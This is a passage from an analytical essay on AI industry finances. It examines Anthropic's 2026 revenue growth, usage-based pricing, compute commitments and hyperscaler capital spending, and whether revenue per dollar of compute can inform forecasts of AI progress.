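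Better models could explain that growth, but so could customers gradually adopting abilities that models already had. A bank that gave the same coding agent to nine times as many programmers would also spend nine times as much. The share of large customers using both Anthropic's developer platform and one of its own applications rose from around 30% to over 50% in nine months, which looks more like wider adoption than better models. The evidence from productivity studies is also mixed. Demirer and colleagues found a sharp rise in coding activity after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, while He and colleagues found an equally large jump in a month without a new model. A better test would compare customers who received a new model with similar customers who kept the old one.

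More use brought Anthropic more revenue, because most of its customers pay by the amount they use. Usage-based charges made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. The link is weaker for OpenAI's free users, who cost money to serve whether or not they ever pay.

In 2025, OpenAI's revenue covered well under half of its spending, so investors paid for much of its growth in compute. Anthropic came closer to covering its own spending in 2026. In the first nine months of the year, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, although it has since committed to much higher spending.

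### Whether buyers pay for the newest models

Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of ability has fallen by about 47% a quarter. The price would fall whether buyers wanted only the newest models or most of them still bought the older abilities from cheaper suppliers. Determining which is happening requires data on what customers spent.

Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is only about 3% of the revenue it would otherwise have had. The loss would have been many times larger if customers had kept buying the same level of ability at the falling market price, so most of them must have moved to newer models or not shopped around. The $600 million is Anthropic's own estimate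 and does not count customers who left for a competitor.

Buyers have a good reason to prefer the better model when a person checks the result. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) treats an agent task with 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens as typical. At the prices Sacra lists, each attempt costs $0.24 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $1.20 with Claude Fable 5.1. If the person checking earns $50 an hour, the more expensive model pays for the 96-cent difference by saving just over a minute of checking.

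Scarcity may also explain high prices. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. Its 85% margin after serving costs may therefore fall once supply catches up, even if customers value its models just as highly.

A developer's revenue also depends on how its models compare with those of its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower third quarter partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra came out only in September, so it can explain little of the slowdown. But if customers do switch whenever a competitor takes the lead, part of the revenue a company gains from a larger training run is revenue its rivals lose. A single company's figures would then overstate what the industry gains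 from more compute.

### The bills that future revenue has to cover

After first-quarter earnings, the Financial Times reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. If everything they bought lasted five years and investors required a 10% return, the equipment would have to earn about $190 billion a year on top of the cost of electricity and staff. By comparison, Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter was $68 billion at an annual rate.

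The comparison understates the return on AI compute, because these companies also use their data centres for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services, and buildings last longer than five years. Adding their cloud revenue to the AI developers' revenue would overstate it, because when Anthropic pays Amazon for compute, the payment is Amazon's revenue and Anthropic's cost. Only the money from Anthropic's own customers can support both companies for long.

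Anthropic has signed contracts for about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. To keep its revenue per dollar of compute at 1.72 on that amount, it would need about $120 billion of revenue, 3.4 times what it booked in the previous 12 months. Sacra estimates that its annualized revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October.

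About $447.5 billion of the total falls before the end of 2030, or $105 billion a year on average. At the same ratio, that spending would require about $180 billion of revenue a year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* considers that manageable if growth continues, but warns that demand for Claude Code and other products may be close to saturation. More than half of the Fortune 500 already spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Much of the growth would therefore have to come from existing customers spending more.

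Anthropic can cancel its contract with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice from early 2027. But Tully calculates that about 70% of the $630 billion in the contracts he examined cannot be cancelled.

The reported forecasts for OpenAI are less clear. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) cited unnamed sources who expected OpenAI's loss to more than double to $17 billion that year. That figure probably refers to cash burn, the cash a company pays out beyond what it takes in. It can't be the operating loss, which had already reached $20.9 billion in 2025. Comparing the forecast with OpenAI's operating loss would wrongly suggest that the company's finances were about to improve.

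### Investors, competition and hindsight

One objection to revenue as a measure is that investors can pay for compute for years before customers do. Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), though some of the shares were sold by existing holders. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that another $26 billion came from chip and cloud companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Broadcom and AMD. Those four also supply Anthropic with computing capacity or hardware, so some of their money will return to them as sales. Even before the IPO, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit, enough to pay the next year's commitments twice.

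The compute bought with such funding still counts in the cost, so the funding does not hide poor returns. But forecasters cannot use a ratio below 1 to predict when progress will stall. OpenAI, for example, ran large losses in 2025 and kept building. How long investors will wait depends on their expectations, which can change quickly. Some investors valued Anthropic at $2 trillion in October, then at $1.5 trillion a week later, and its first trades in November put it above $2 trillion again.

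Investors' money can also reach a developer through its customers. Five unnamed customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. If any of them are start-ups that spend more than they earn, part of this revenue depends on the same investors continuing to fund losses.

Competition creates a different problem, since it can push prices far below what the work is worth. Suppose competitors had forced Anthropic to charge no more than its serving costs in the first half of 2026. With the same use, its revenue would have been $2.4 billion instead of $16.3 billion, and its ratio 0.27 instead of 1.8. The lower ratio would badly understate AI's usefulness, because customers would have received the same work. It would still correctly indicate a problem with affordability, because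 no private developer could pay for training out of such revenue.

The hardest objection to answer is that this criticism relies on hindsight. OpenAI's published series starts in 2023, and in 2020 there was almost no revenue from large language models to extrapolate, so Thompson and colleagues used the data that existed.

The forecasters could still have used wage statistics, which were available in 2020, to estimate what buyers might pay. Workers in the 44 occupations in GDPval earn about $3 trillion a year. If employers paid AI developers between 0.1% and 10% of that, revenue would be between $3 billion and $300 billion a year. This range is very wide, and it is easy to choose one that contains the answer once the answer is known. But it spans a factor of 100, while the 2020 forecast gave two prices for the same ImageNet target that differed by a factor of 100 million.

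A forecaster could also have worked out how much revenue a given training run would need. A $100 billion run pays for itself if employers pay $1,000 for each of 100 million workers over the model's life, plus the cost of running the model. The $1,000 is 2% of a $50,000 annual salary. Readers could then have judged whether a model was likely to save that much, without any record of past sales. They could not easily have known in 2020 how many kinds of work a single model would do, although GPT-3 gave a hint that year.

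The difficulty remains even with a revenue series. According to press reports collected by Quartz (2026), Anthropic was expected in May 2026, about six weeks before the second quarter ended, to make an operating profit of $559 million for the quarter and spend 56 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute. It actually made $974 million and spent 48 cents. Some of the contracts it has signed since then run until 2045.
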